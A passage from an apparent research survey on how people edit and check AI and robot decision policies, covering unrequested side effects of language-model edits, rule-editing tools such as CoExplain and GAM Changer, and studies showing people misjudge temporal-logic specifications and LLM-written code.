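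In InterPReT, the language model is explicitly instructed to fill gaps from its own knowledge. One participant told the car to move over when it reached the edge of the track, so that it wouldn't go off. The model wrote a line of code that measured how far the car was beyond the edge, which is zero until the car has already left the track. That line only detects the failure the participant wanted to prevent, though other parts of the program or the training may have made up for this.

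Demonstrations can also change what an instruction means. Zhu and colleagues point out that if someone says "go fast" but drives slowly, the system treats that slow speed as fast. It can't follow an instruction to drive faster than the demonstration.

The model may also put some of its choices where the user won't see them. Berenz and colleagues had the model write both a readable script that states when the robot should do what and ordinary Python code for sensing and moving. Without guidelines, the model split the decision logic about evenly, with 40 elements in the script and 41 in Python. An expert then wrote guidelines that told the model to keep the logic in the script and never to hide safety limits in Python. With these guidelines, the script held 76 elements and the Python code held 19.

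Both versions worked, so a user who only watched the robot might not have noticed a difference. But someone who read the script written without guidelines would have missed about half of the logic, and could not have changed that half by editing the script.

Most of these studies used language models that were small or already old by late 2026, and newer models probably make fewer outright mistakes. A better model can also better predict what people usually want, but it would still have to ask this particular owner how far the robot may go from its post.

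### Changes that nobody requested

A language model may also rewrite parts of a program that the request had nothing to do with. InterPReT makes this especially likely. When the user adds an instruction, the language model writes a new program from scratch, using the complete list of instructions, and training then sets all the numbers again. A new instruction about corners could therefore change how the car drives on a straight road.

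Zhu and colleagues measured the average speed of every version the InterPReT group trained and found that it rose by about 1.2 with each new version. They didn't report which situations each version handled differently from the one before.

The script language that Berenz and colleagues used should limit such changes, because its statements are independent and their order doesn't matter. They built the greeting robot through six successive instructions and report that the model added each one without substantially restructuring the script. This is encouraging, but it is their own description of a single sequence of edits. An addition can also change behaviour even when the older lines stay the same. When two actions need the same part of the robot, the one with the higher priority runs, so a new action can stop an old one from running.

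The most direct evidence of unrequested changes comes from *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2025), a study of 20 experienced football players with no programming background. Each player wore a mixed-reality headset and taught a tactic by acting it out and explaining it aloud. GPT-5 mini turned this into a program, shown as a chart of actions and conditions. The player could mark a part of the chart, or pause a simulation of the tactic, and say what was wrong. The model then repaired the program, with instructions to make only local changes.

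To measure correctness, players watched the program play and scored it against a list of requirements. To measure completeness, they drew the chart they had wanted, and the researchers calculated how much of it appeared in the program's chart. Most players had time for only one round of feedback. Average completeness rose by a statistically significant 16.7 percentage points. Average correctness rose by 6.9 points, which was not statistically significant, and it varied more between players after the repairs than before.

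Seven of the 20 players saw no improvement in either measure. The most common cause was a program that got stuck waiting for a condition that never came true, and the system couldn't show the player which condition it was. In two cases, the repair deleted branches that the player wanted to keep. One of these players had ended their feedback by saying that they could stop there. The model treated this as an instruction and cut the program short.

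The deletions had an avoidable cause. To save time, the researchers did not give the model the players' original demonstrations for this kind of repair. The players assumed the system remembered what they had taught it, so they mentioned only what was new. People assume the same when they give feedback to another person, so other systems that discard earlier context could easily have this problem.

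Completeness is also a one-sided measure of side effects. It falls when a repair deletes something the player wanted, but it doesn't fall when a repair adds something they didn't want. None of these studies measured the side-effect share, and some came closer than others:

| Study | Who writes the change | Nearest thing to a measure of side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Trivedi and colleagues | Person | Score on the whole task |
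| Styrud and colleagues | Person and assistant | Score from one fixed starting arrangement per task |
| Zhu and colleagues | Language model | Speed in untaught conditions, without comparing successive versions |
| Woods and Seifi | Language model | None |
| Kim and colleagues | Language model | Share of the wanted chart that is present before and after a repair |
| Berenz and colleagues | Language model | Researchers' description of how much each instruction changed the script |

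As with the kitchen trees, Zhu and colleagues could still count the places where successive versions of a person's program differ, but nobody recorded which differences the person wanted.

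## When people rewrite a model's decision rules, what is gained and what is lost?

The study that comes closest to measuring side effects is about predictions instead of actions. Chen and colleagues built an editor called CoExplain and tested people's rewritten models on cases that suited the people's rules and on cases the original model had learned from. In a model that only makes predictions, any side effect of an edit appears in the predictions themselves. The edit can't lead the model into unfamiliar situations, as it can with a robot, because the model doesn't influence which case comes next.

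### From rules to a network and back

CoExplain starts with a neural network that sorts cases into "high" and "low", for example people by income. To make the network readable, the software trains a decision tree as a proxy for it. When a person writes their own tree, the software builds a new network that gives the same answers as that tree, and the new network makes the predictions from then on.

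Suppose someone writes this tree:

```
Older than 45?
  yes → high
  no  → Over 40 hours a week?   yes: high.   no: low.
```

The software turns each test into two neurons, the small calculating units of a network. One outputs a value near 1 when the answer is yes, and the other when it is no:

```
yes = 1 / (1 + exp(45 − age))
no  = 1 / (1 + exp(age − 45))
```

A second layer works out which path a case takes through the tree. The path to the middle leaf requires a "no" to the first test and a "yes" to the second. If p and q are the values of the neurons for those two answers, the layer computes max(0, p + q − 1), which is 1 when both are 1 and 0 when either is 0. The last layer adds up the values of the paths that lead to "high" and caps the sum at 1.

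In this form, the software can improve the person's rules by training. The cautious option adjusts only the cut-offs, perhaps from 45 to 43, and the user can lock any cut-off they want to keep. The bolder option adds spare neurons and lets training change everything, so tests may appear, vanish or move. The software then trains a new tree to imitate the result. During this training it minimises

```
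prediction errors
  + λ₁ × disagreement with the user's predictions
  + λ₂ × distance from the user's tree
```

The distance is the number of insertions, deletions and changes that would turn one tree into the other. The user sets λ₁ and λ₂ with two sliders. The revised tree appears beside the user's tree with a list of the changes, and the user can accept some or all of them.

These limits are looser than they may seem. When the software restructures a tree, it can still change a locked rule, because locking only raises the penalty for doing so. The revised tree also again only approximates the network. In the study, trees agreed with their networks in about 97% of cases, so someone who followed a tree perfectly would still mispredict the network about three times in 100.

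### A deliberate mismatch

The study had 43 participants, aged 19 to 30, from one university. Their 18 majors included psychology, business, computing and medicine. Each participant worked on predicting income, house prices and heart disease from four or five features. Fifteen people could only read the model's tree, 14 wrote and edited a tree by hand, and 14 did so with CoExplain's help.

Chen and colleagues gave people and the model different knowledge. They split the income and heart disease data by gender, and the house data into houses younger and older than 50 years. They trained the original model on one part of each dataset and derived a short "guideline" tree from the other part. They gave this tree to the participants as background knowledge. A participant might therefore have had rules that suited men while the model had learned from data on women. They wanted to imitate someone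 whose textbook knowledge doesn't quite fit the cases they meet in practice.

The instructions warned participants that both the guideline and the AI could be wrong, but didn't reveal the data the model had learned from. The two editing groups used the guideline as a starting point for their own trees. The study therefore shows what happens when people replace a model's rules, a much larger change than correcting one line.

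| Average result | Read-only | Edited by hand | Edited with CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original population | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on the guideline population | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Distance from the guideline tree | 13.7 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| Edits made | – | 14.1 | 9.0 |
| Rounds of editing | – | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Minutes spent editing | – | 7.2 | 3.4 |

The original model did no better than chance on the guideline population. The hand-edited models were 22 points more accurate on that population but 19 points less accurate on the original population. The loss is better established than the gain, because accuracy on the original population differed significantly between the groups, while the main effect of group on guideline accuracy was not significant. The differences in guideline accuracy also varied significantly from task to task, so the averages may not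 describe any single task well.

The groups may not be fully comparable either. Before building CoExplain, the researchers had 14 people edit rules without an assistant to find out what help they needed. The main evaluation includes data from that study, and the participant labels suggest those 14 people were the hand-editing group. If so, they took part before the assistant existed, although the paper reports random assignment.

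### A side effect or a new standard?

The 19-point loss in accuracy looks like a side effect. The people who edited by hand were trying to write more accurate rules that they agreed with, and they didn't know about the population for which predictions got worse. If an organisation kept using such a model on that original population, it would get about 19 more cases wrong in every 100.

But the loss could also be the intended result of moving to another standard. The researchers treated the guideline as the target, and the edited models improved when measured against it. If two populations need different answers for the same features, a model that follows one population's rules has to depart from the other's.

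In two of the tasks, the editors couldn't have avoided this. Gender wasn't among the features for income or heart disease, so no test could limit the new rules to one gender, just as the cleaning robot can't follow a nap rule if it can't detect a sleeping baby. But the age of a house was a feature, so someone who knew about the split could have put "older than 50 years?" at the top of the house tree and kept separate rules on each side.

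The results with CoExplain suggest that roughly half the loss was avoidable. People who had its help lost 9 points of accuracy on the original population, compared with 19 for those who edited by hand, and their average accuracy on the guideline population was no lower. The hand editors may have lost the extra 10 points because they followed the guideline's form more closely. This could matter to a lender that has to apply a written policy exactly, but hardly to someone who only wants correct predictions.

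Which model is best depends on the cases it will meet. If a share s of them comes from the guideline population, the hand-edited model is more accurate than the original when

```
59.8(1 − s) + 71.4s  >  78.9(1 − s) + 49.5s
```

which holds when s is above 47%. For the models edited with CoExplain, the threshold is 26%. Both are rough, because they rest on averages over three different tasks and on the uncertain guideline figures.

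Accuracy also understates how much behaviour changed. A fall from 78.9% to 59.8% means that at least 19 predictions in 100 changed. But if the new rules corrected all 21 of the original's errors, they must also have introduced 40 new ones, for a total of 61 changed predictions. The study compares the groups' accuracy but doesn't count changed predictions, so its results aren't enough to calculate a side-effect share.

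### Knowing what the model will do

People in the editing groups were much better at predicting their model's answers. In each task, participants guessed the AI's answer in 20 cases, first without seeing its tree and then with the tree in view.

| Correct guesses without the tree → with it | Read-only | Edited by hand | Edited with CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 67% → 77% | 81% → 88% | 81% → 92% |
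| House prices | 62% → 62% | 83% → 90% | 81% → 88% |
| Heart disease | 61% → 74% | 89% → 93% | 84% → 94% |

Chen and colleagues attribute this to the generation effect, the finding that people remember material better if they produce it themselves. But the groups were predicting different models. The editors predicted a model that followed rules they had written, starting from a guideline they had just studied, whereas the read-only group had to learn unfamiliar rules that often contradicted that guideline. One editor said, "I know the rule well because I created it." A study could isolate the benefit of writing rules by asking some participants to predict a model that somebody else had edited.

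The read-only group's result for house prices is striking because anyone who followed the tree correctly would have guessed about 97% of the answers. One person in that group objected that an extra bedroom lowered the predicted price when "logically it should be high". The lower prediction may be reasonable, because if two houses have the same living area, the one with more bedrooms has smaller rooms or less space for everything else.

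CoExplain's users accepted about 90% of its changes. A pharmacy student welcomed help with the cut-off for maximum heart rate, which they didn't know. Others objected when the software dropped features they considered important, or were confused when it swapped the order of two tests. One participant kept none of their own structure because they assumed the AI's would be better. A high acceptance rate can therefore reflect good suggestions or deference to the AI.

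All the gains in accuracy for one participant's income tree came from the software. The tree began at 66.0% accuracy, and the software's first four changes raised it to 71.8%. The participant accepted these and made further edits, which lowered accuracy to 68.6%. The software brought it back to 71.9%, the participant's next edits lowered it very slightly, and a last round of automatic changes raised it to 73.8%. The participant may still have liked the tree better after each of their own edits.

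In a demonstration by the same researchers, a general-purpose language model made less restrained edits. Asked to improve an income tree with minimal changes, it altered every cut-off except one. One test in its version also referred to "hours-per-week", although the feature was named "working-hours".

Editing may also take less time than teaching by example. In a simulation of the heart disease task, the researchers retrained the original model on cases labelled according to the guideline. The model needed 148 labelled cases to match the average result of CoExplain's users. The researchers estimate that a person would take 16 minutes to label that many, compared with 3.4 minutes for editing. This comparison assumes that the labeller makes no mistakes, and the editing time excludes the time people spent learning the tool.

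### Sense before accuracy

In the earlier study with 14 people, the guideline rules were more accurate than the participants' own, and the screen showed an accuracy figure. Most participants still preferred rules that made sense to them. One said, "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic."

Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, measured a similar preference. They asked 100 online workers which words would help software tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Beside each word was a score, invented by the researchers, that supposedly showed how much the word would help. A word's emotional strength influenced people's choices about three times as much as its score did.

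People who trust a displayed score don't necessarily end up with a better model. In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues had 25 people with some training in machine learning decide which words a real model should use, one word at a time. Performance rose from 0.767 to 0.807, where 1 is perfect, on the reviews used to calculate the displayed score. It fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on reviews not used for feedback, a change small enough to be chance. The participants' choices had suited the particular reviews behind the score.

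People can also be right to prefer sensible rules when the data are misleading. The pneumonia model that Wang and colleagues edited predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, probably because they had received earlier and more intensive care. The pattern was real, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have denied these patients the care that kept them alive. The team removed asthma's effect from the model. If that edit made the model less accurate on old records, this would be a poor reason to reject it, because the records describe patients who got the extra care.

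### Reshaping one curve at a time

The team's editor, GAM Changer, plots one feature's effect on the prediction as a curve. The user selects part of the curve and can drag it, flatten it, draw a straight line across it, or have the software make the smallest changes needed so that it never falls.

An edit can affect different people depending on the tool used. In a model for sepsis in children, the risk curve wobbled as breathing rate rose. Replacing the curve with a straight line would have removed the wobbles, but also a plateau at rates common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who seldom need treatment for sepsis. The physician chose the smallest-changes tool, which kept the plateau. Someone without that medical knowledge could easily have mistaken the plateau for another fault.

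The physician made the sepsis edits after discussing them with three researchers on a call. A machine-learning researcher made the pneumonia edits with a physician's advice. Wang and colleagues also tested the tool with seven data scientists, all of whom already built this type of model at work. None of these cases shows how well a physician would edit a model alone.

This design makes some side effects impossible. If a user edits the age curve only above 100, the scores of younger patients do not change. The software can report accuracy for all patients, for those in the edited range, or for a subgroup such as women. In the edit for patients over 100, the small drop in overall accuracy came entirely from the two new errors in that range. The researchers report no such figures for their other edits.

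Even experienced editors disagreed about what counts as a fault. In a loan model, applicants with almost no debt had a lower predicted chance of repaying than those with slightly more. Five of the seven data scientists found this plausible, because people with no debt often have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five raised these applicants' scores anyway, one because they thought having no debt shouldn't lower an applicant's score. Another wouldn't change the scores without asking a finance expert. The data scientists would therefore disagree about whether the applicants whose scores rose were target cases or side effects.

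### Placing a rule over the model

An organisation may want to change one rule immediately and leave the rest of a complex model alone. *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (Daly, Mattetti and colleagues, 2022) describes software that does this without retraining. The software explains a prediction with a readable rule, lets the user edit the rule, and applies the difference to future cases.

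Suppose a bank's model usually approves applicants who are over 30, earn more than 50,000 and have a master's degree. The bank lowers the age limit to 26, and a 28-year-old who meets the other two conditions applies. This applicant satisfies the new rule but not the old one. In the "soft" version, the software changes the applicant's age to 31 and reruns the original model, which may still predict a rejection because of something else in the application, such as a large unpaid debt. In the "hard" version, the software follows the new rule and approves the loan whatever the model predicts.

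With the soft version, an edit like this changes only cases that satisfy one rule but not the other, so a 45-year-old with the same income and degree gets the same answer as before. The hard version can also approve a 45-year-old who satisfies both rules but whom the model had refused for another reason. Multiple edits can contradict each other, which Daly and colleagues avoided by using rules that did not conflict in their experiments.

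The corrections in those experiments came from rules that an algorithm, not a person, had learned from the complete dataset, while the model they corrected had seen only part of it. On four standard datasets, the soft version generally improved accuracy between rounds of retraining. When the original model had seen only 2% of the data, the hard version quickly overtook a model that learned from new labels, while the soft version fell behind because it still depended on a very weak model. These results show how overlays can perform when the editor is well informed. The researchers measured accuracy across all test cases, without separating those that the edits should have left alone.

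Most evidence from real users is about their opinions. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), an overview of the field, describes a study in which people were more satisfied with a rule-based system when they could create, edit or remove its rules. It also warns that people who see explanations for an unrepresentative set of cases may come to trust a model whose logic is wrong elsewhere.

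### Changing the words behind an email sorter

An early form of this editing is explanatory debugging, in which software explains a prediction and the user corrects the explanation. Kulesza and colleagues tested it in 2015 with their program for sorting hockey and baseball messages. None of the 40 people who could edit the program's word list were experienced programmers. On average, they added 34.5 words and removed 7.4 of the original ten, so the final program relied mostly on words they had chosen.

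The program gives each folder a score:

```
folder's share of labelled messages
  × probability of each word in the message, given that folder
```

A word's probability is the number of times it occurs in the folder divided by the folder's total word count. When a user makes a word more important, the program adds imaginary occurrences of it.

Under this formula, strengthening one word weakens the others. Suppose "goalie" accounts for 10 of 100 word occurrences in the hockey folder, and a user adds 100 imaginary occurrences of "hockey". The probability of "goalie" falls from 10% to 5%. The program is now less likely to classify a message as hockey if it contains "goalie" but not "hockey", even though the user wanted the program to recognise hockey more readily.

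The first part of the score can have an even wider effect. If a user labels many more hockey messages than baseball messages, every unlabelled message becomes more likely to be classified as hockey, whatever it contains. Few people understood this. After the task, participants who could edit words averaged only 1.8 out of 8 on questions about folder size, compared with 14.1 out of 16 on questions about words.

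The editing group still scored 52% higher in total, at 15.8 out of 24, than the people who could only label messages. The questions were about short messages on swimming and tennis, so people couldn't answer them by remembering their own edits, as they could with CoExplain. But the editing group could also see a list of important words during the test, which the others couldn't.

Kulesza and colleagues reported overall accuracy but didn't separately measure what happened to messages the user hadn't meant to affect. Their program already produced much of the information needed to measure this, because after each edit it put a grey background behind every message whose predicted folder had just changed.

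## Can people tell whether an edited policy is correct?

A list of changed cases, like the greyed messages in Kulesza and colleagues' program, shows where an edit had an effect. Someone still has to decide whether the edited policy is acceptable. For the owner of the cleaning robot, that could involve any of three skills:

- To predict a decision, the owner works out what the robot will do if the baby is asleep and the battery is low.
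- To check a run, the owner reads a record of one afternoon and decides whether the robot obeyed the rule about naps.
- To judge every run, the owner decides whether there is any possible afternoon on which the robot would run out of power in the middle of a room.

Safe editing requires the owner to judge every run, because the robot will meet situations that nobody has recorded or thought of. But most of the evidence that people understand readable policies, including the gains with CoExplain, is about predicting single decisions.

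### Predicting one decision

The format of a policy affects how well people predict its actions. Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, had 231 people online watch four short clips of a simulated car on a motorway and predict the car's next actions in each. They then repeated the predictions with a description of the car's policy. Depending on the group, this was a decision tree, ordinary text, simplified and indented text, or a program of if-else statements.

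People with the tree predicted best. The researchers estimate that the tree added slightly more than one correct answer out of four compared with either kind of text. But people rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree, so their ratings were a poor guide to which format helped them. However, on a score that measured improvement and took confidence into account, people with little computing experience did better with the simplified text than with the tree.

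Before predicting anything, each person watched a one-minute video of the car either finishing or crashing. The same policy produced both videos. People who saw the car finish had a more favourable attitude to it afterwards, but they didn't predict its behaviour significantly better. Someone who watches an edited robot work for one afternoon without trouble could easily be reassured in the same way.

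### Reading a rule correctly

To check a run, a person needs a rule to check it against. Engineers often write such rules as specifications, precise statements of what a system must always or never do. Many use linear temporal logic, which divides time into steps and adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not":

```
always x        x holds now and at every later step
eventually x    x holds now or at some later step
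next x          x holds at the next step
x until y       y holds at some step, and x holds at every step before it
```

Even trained people misread temporal logic operators that look like ordinary English words. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested students from a university logic course and researchers who had used temporal logic before. Half of the 57 students in one round misunderstood "until". They thought "red until green" allowed the red light to stay on forever, but the formula requires the green light to come on at some point.

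Another question asked for a formula to express that a red light is on in exactly one step, though not necessarily the first. A typical wrong answer was:

```
eventually (red and next (always not red))
```

This seems to describe a light that comes on once and then stays off. But consider this run:

```
off, on, off, on, off, off, off, ...
```

The light comes on twice, yet the run satisfies the formula, because at the fourth step the light is on and from the fifth it is always off. The author of the formula assumed that "eventually" refers to the first time the light comes on, when in fact any time will do. A correct formula also keeps the light off beforehand:

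```
(not red) until (red and next (always not red))
```

Fifteen students made the same assumption, as did several of the researchers.

People also left out "always", which was the most common error when they wrote formulas. Without it, the rule "if the battery is low, dock" applies only to the first step. A robot that starts with a full battery would satisfy this rule even if it never docked.

Students and researchers made more mistakes writing formulas than reading them. Students were wrong 47% of the time when translating English into logic and about 23% of the time when translating logic into English. For researchers, the error rates were 28% and about 15%. A person who wants to protect an edit with a formal rule is therefore more likely to make a mistake when writing the rule than when reading one.

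### Judging every run

*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people could judge all the runs that a specification allows. Its 62 participants included members of the public and people who worked with formal specifications. In a capture-the-flag game on a grid, a blue player had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never moved. Participants saw the starting position and a set of constraints on blue's route, and had to decide whether blue would win on every route that met the constraints.

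Here is an invented example in the same style:

```
At some point in steps 1 to 10, blue is at the flag.
At some point in steps 11 to 20, blue is at home.
Throughout steps 1 to 10, blue is at least two squares from red.
```

This specification is invalid because nothing keeps blue away from red after step 10. Blue could meet all three constraints and still walk into a red player on the way home, although it is easy to picture a route that meets them and wins.

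Participants judged whether each specification was valid, allowed blue to lose, or had no route that could satisfy it. They averaged 13.6 correct answers out of 30, or 45%. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

The participants approved valid specifications more often than they rejected them, but they did the same with specifications that allowed a loss. Wrongly approving a policy is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one, because the faulty policy goes into use.

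One likely reason is that correctly approving a specification takes more work than rejecting one. A person can reject a specification after finding one losing route, but has to rule out every losing route to approve it correctly. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. The owner who chose Edit C for the cleaning robot could have made the same mistake by picturing a quiet nap and not considering other outcomes.

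Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as English text and some as trees. The format made no significant difference to how well they did, though they tended to prefer the text. The trees set out the same constraints as the other formats but didn't have an action at each leaf, as a policy tree does, so the result doesn't show how well people would judge a policy tree.

The 13 participants who were familiar with formal specifications scored somewhat better than the others, but their scores varied widely. They were very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong. The other participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice.

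The participants were new to the game and had one session to learn it. An owner who has lived with a robot for a year knows much more about what can happen in the house. A tree with one fixed action per leaf also allows only one action in each situation, while a set of constraints can allow several. But the owner would still have to consider every combination of naps, battery levels and dirty floors, and how one combination leads to another.

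Siu and colleagues also re-analysed the answers that Greenman and colleagues had collected about whether a single run satisfied a formula. People did better at this than at judging every run, though they were all trained in logic and had only two answers to choose from. They seemed to have more trouble with runs that violated the formula than with runs that satisfied it. In the smallest group, correct answers about violating runs did not significantly outnumber wrong ones, but that group had only 11 students, too few to conclude much from.

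Researchers had rarely checked whether people could use formal specifications in this way. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal-logic specifications as interpretable, but none had tested that claim on anyone other than the papers' own authors.

### Making people work through examples

If people approve because they consider too few runs, making them produce some might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested this with 55 people in a similar game. Before answering, two groups had to draw routes on the grid that met the constraints. They needed three winning routes to call a specification valid, or one losing route to call it invalid. In one of these groups, software rejected any route that broke the constraints. A third group did not have to draw anything.

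| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, and drawing about doubled the time people spent. The researchers excluded people who gave up, which left only about 15 in each group, so they could have missed a modest improvement. The overall accuracy of 65% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 45%, because participants now chose between two answers instead of three and could expect to get half right by guessing.

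The routes people drew help explain why the exercise didn't work. In the group without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the constraints, so many people had misunderstood what the specification allowed. But some who understood it still approved an invalid specification, because they drew three allowed routes that won and missed one that lost. When a specification was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn routes that met the constraints than people who correctly rejected it. Some of those who correctly rejected one had drawn a losing route that it didn't allow.

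Three wins are weak evidence that an edited policy is correct. If 1 in 20 allowed routes ends in a loss, three routes chosen at random will all be wins 86% of the time. People don't choose routes at random, and someone trying to draw winning routes is even less likely to find a loss.

The tendency to approve did not clearly reappear in this experiment, since accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications. The tendency may depend on how researchers ask the question, or this experiment, which was smaller, may have failed to detect it.

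### Reviewing a language model's work

When a language model writes an edit, the person's main job is to review it. Programmers who reviewed a model's work showed a similar tendency to approve it. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) studied 86 Python programmers. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each with an assertion written by a language model, and had to say whether each assertion was correct. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if, in this case, the function's result breaks a stated condition.

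They were right about 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases. The mistakes in an assertion can be subtle. In an example from the paper, a function should return "true" if any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The model's assertion requires that, whenever the function returns "true", two unequal numbers in the list are that close. If the list is 2, 2, 9 and the threshold is 1, "true" is correct because the two 2s are zero apart, but the assertion doesn't count equal numbers and raises an error. It also checks nothing when the function returns "false".

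At these rates, review would only modestly reduce the share of assertions that are wrong. Suppose one assertion in ten is wrong. Reviewers who performed as in the experiment would approve 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones. About 7% of the approved assertions would then be wrong, compared with 10% before the review, and the reviewers would have rejected about a quarter of the correct ones. People might review differently if they knew that most assertions were right.

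Most of the assertions came with an English comment explaining them. Overall, the comments didn't improve participants' judgement. Participants were less accurate with inaccurate comments than with accurate ones, and more confident with an inaccurate comment than with none. This is a concern for systems such as InterPReT, in which users read an English summary of a program they can't read themselves. An inaccurate summary may make them more willing to accept the program.

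People who don't program can judge an AI's code only by its explanation. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) gave ten marketing and sales professionals a language model's analyses of sales data, described in plain language. The researchers warned them with every task that the AI often made mistakes, asked them to list any shortcomings, and offered a bonus to those who did best. Participants still missed serious flaws. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000, and five of the ten didn't notice.

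Participants were better at spotting something wrong in the explanation than something missing from it. Most didn't notice that an analysis of sales peaks had ignored holidays, although marketing professionals know how much holidays matter. This is discouraging for editing, because an explanation of an edit will often describe the intended change and leave out the side effects.

Virk and Liu then tried two improvements with 18 other professionals. When they divided the explanation into clear steps, eight of nine people noticed the pricing flaw. When they also listed two alternatives to each of the AI's choices, only four of nine did, perhaps because the alternatives were technical and distracting. But in four of the eight tasks, people found the most flaws when they saw alternatives. The groups were too small to show which kinds of task benefit from alternatives.

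### Choosing between versions

Siu and colleagues had another suggestion, which was to show people several specifications and ask which one is valid. This might counteract the tendency to approve, because nobody can approve all of them. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, tested a version of this idea with a tool called PICK, which works as follows:

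1. The user describes a rule in ordinary words, and a language model writes several formal versions of it.
2. Software finds concrete cases that the versions treat differently.
3. The user accepts or rejects each case. A vote counts against every version that disagrees with it, and two such votes normally eliminate a version.
4. This continues until one version has enough support or none is left.

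If no version survives, the user learns that something is wrong with the versions, the description or their own judgements.

The experiments covered patterns that recognise text, such as valid dates, and access policies, which determine who may view or change a file. In each experiment, one group of 50 people read the versions and picked one or said none was right. Two other groups of 50 judged concrete cases, one with the versions on screen and one without.

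| Correct result | Read the versions | Judged cases, versions visible | Judged cases, versions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of a and b | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times of day | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates (no version was right) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Access to accounts | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Access to a gradebook | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Access to servers and firewalls | 46% | 60% | 64% |

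People who judged cases were more accurate than the readers in every task. Both groups that judged cases were significantly more accurate in the words, dates and accounts tasks, but only one was in the times and gradebook tasks. The differences in the other two tasks could be due to chance. Seeing the versions made no significant difference.

The group that read the versions did what Siu and colleagues had proposed, and was right in only 22% to 62% of cases. Offering people a choice is therefore not enough if they have to compare abstract rules. Experience didn't solve the problem either. Thirteen people in the reading group said they used text patterns regularly, but none of them got both the words and the dates right.

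PICK was also tested on temporal logic. Participants, who weren't assumed to know the logic, judged runs of coloured lights and ended up with the right formula 56% of the time. In two earlier studies, including that of Greenman and colleagues, trained people who wrote formulas for the same descriptions were right 43% and 44% of the time. The gain was clearest for the description of a light that comes on exactly once. The comparison shows the advantage of judging examples over writing formulas, but the novices still ended up with the wrong result 44% of the time.

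For the cleaning robot, software could compare Edit B with Edit C and find that they differ when the baby is asleep and the battery is low. It could then ask the owner whether the robot should dock or move on, so the owner would not have to do the hard part, which was thinking of the situation. But an owner who wants quiet might see nothing wrong with moving on if shown only that decision. Showing a run that ends with the robot stranded in the hallway would make the harm obvious.

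This method has limits for non-experts. Prasad and colleagues admitted only people with programming experience and gave them the descriptions, so participants didn't have to work out what they wanted. Cases that separate the versions may also miss a fault that all the versions share. The method takes some effort too, since people who reached the right formula in the temporal-logic tasks typically judged between 8 and 16 runs.

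People also make mistakes when they judge cases. In early trials of PICK, a single vote eliminated a version, and many participants had no versions left at the end. Requiring two votes made this less common. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a system that can start with millions of possible rules and asks a person to label runs as acceptable or not. Each label removes every rule that conflicts with it, which makes the search efficient, but one wrong label can remove the right rule.

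### Training people to look for violations

Siu and colleagues also propose training people to look for cases that break a rule, as auditors and some lawyers do. Neither they nor Hurley and colleagues tested such training. Hurley and colleagues suggest first checking whether people who already do this work, such as compliance officers and forensic accountants, judge specifications better than others.

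Some people may adopt this approach without training. One participant in the follow-up study imagined that the robot was trying to get caught. If the constraints left it no way to do so, the participant checked whether it could run out of time instead. This is a better method than looking for wins, because a single route to failure shows that the policy is incorrect. The owner of a cleaning robot could test an edit in the same way, by imagining that the robot is trying to drain its battery.

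Training would probably need to include practice of this kind. Greenman and colleagues cite education research finding that explaining the right answer is rarely enough to correct a misconception. Even a trained person can find only the failures they can imagine, so Hurley and colleagues also suggest having software generate edge cases and show them to the person.

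## How can software check an edit before it takes effect?

Software can search for failures that nobody imagined, and it can do so while the old policy is still in charge. For the cleaning robot, an edit-and-verify loop might go like this:

1. The owner describes the target cases: the baby is asleep and the robot is about to vacuum. The software records them before the owner edits anything, because afterwards it is tempting to regard every change as intended.
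2. The software applies the edit to a copy of the policy. The robot goes on using the original.
3. The software lists the situations in which the copy and the original act differently. Any that lie outside the target cases may be side effects.
4. The software checks the copy against fixed safety rules that no edit may break, such as "never run out of power away from the charger".
5. If the copy can break a rule, the software shows a counterexample, perhaps a nap during which the robot passes its charger with 3% battery and stops in the hallway.
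6. The owner accepts the edit, drops it, or revises it and returns to step 2. The software keeps the original so that the owner can also undo the edit later.

Edit C, which put the nap test above the battery check, would show up in step 3 and fail in step 4. Researchers have mostly built and tested these steps separately. In the cooking game, the software tested retrained trees in simulation but applied people's edits without checking them.

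### Testing in simulation

The simplest check is to run the edited policy many times in a simulator and count the failures. Even a clean record leaves some doubt. Suppose the policy fails in a share p of all runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that n of them are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the failure rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time, solve:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
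n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n        (because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small)
```

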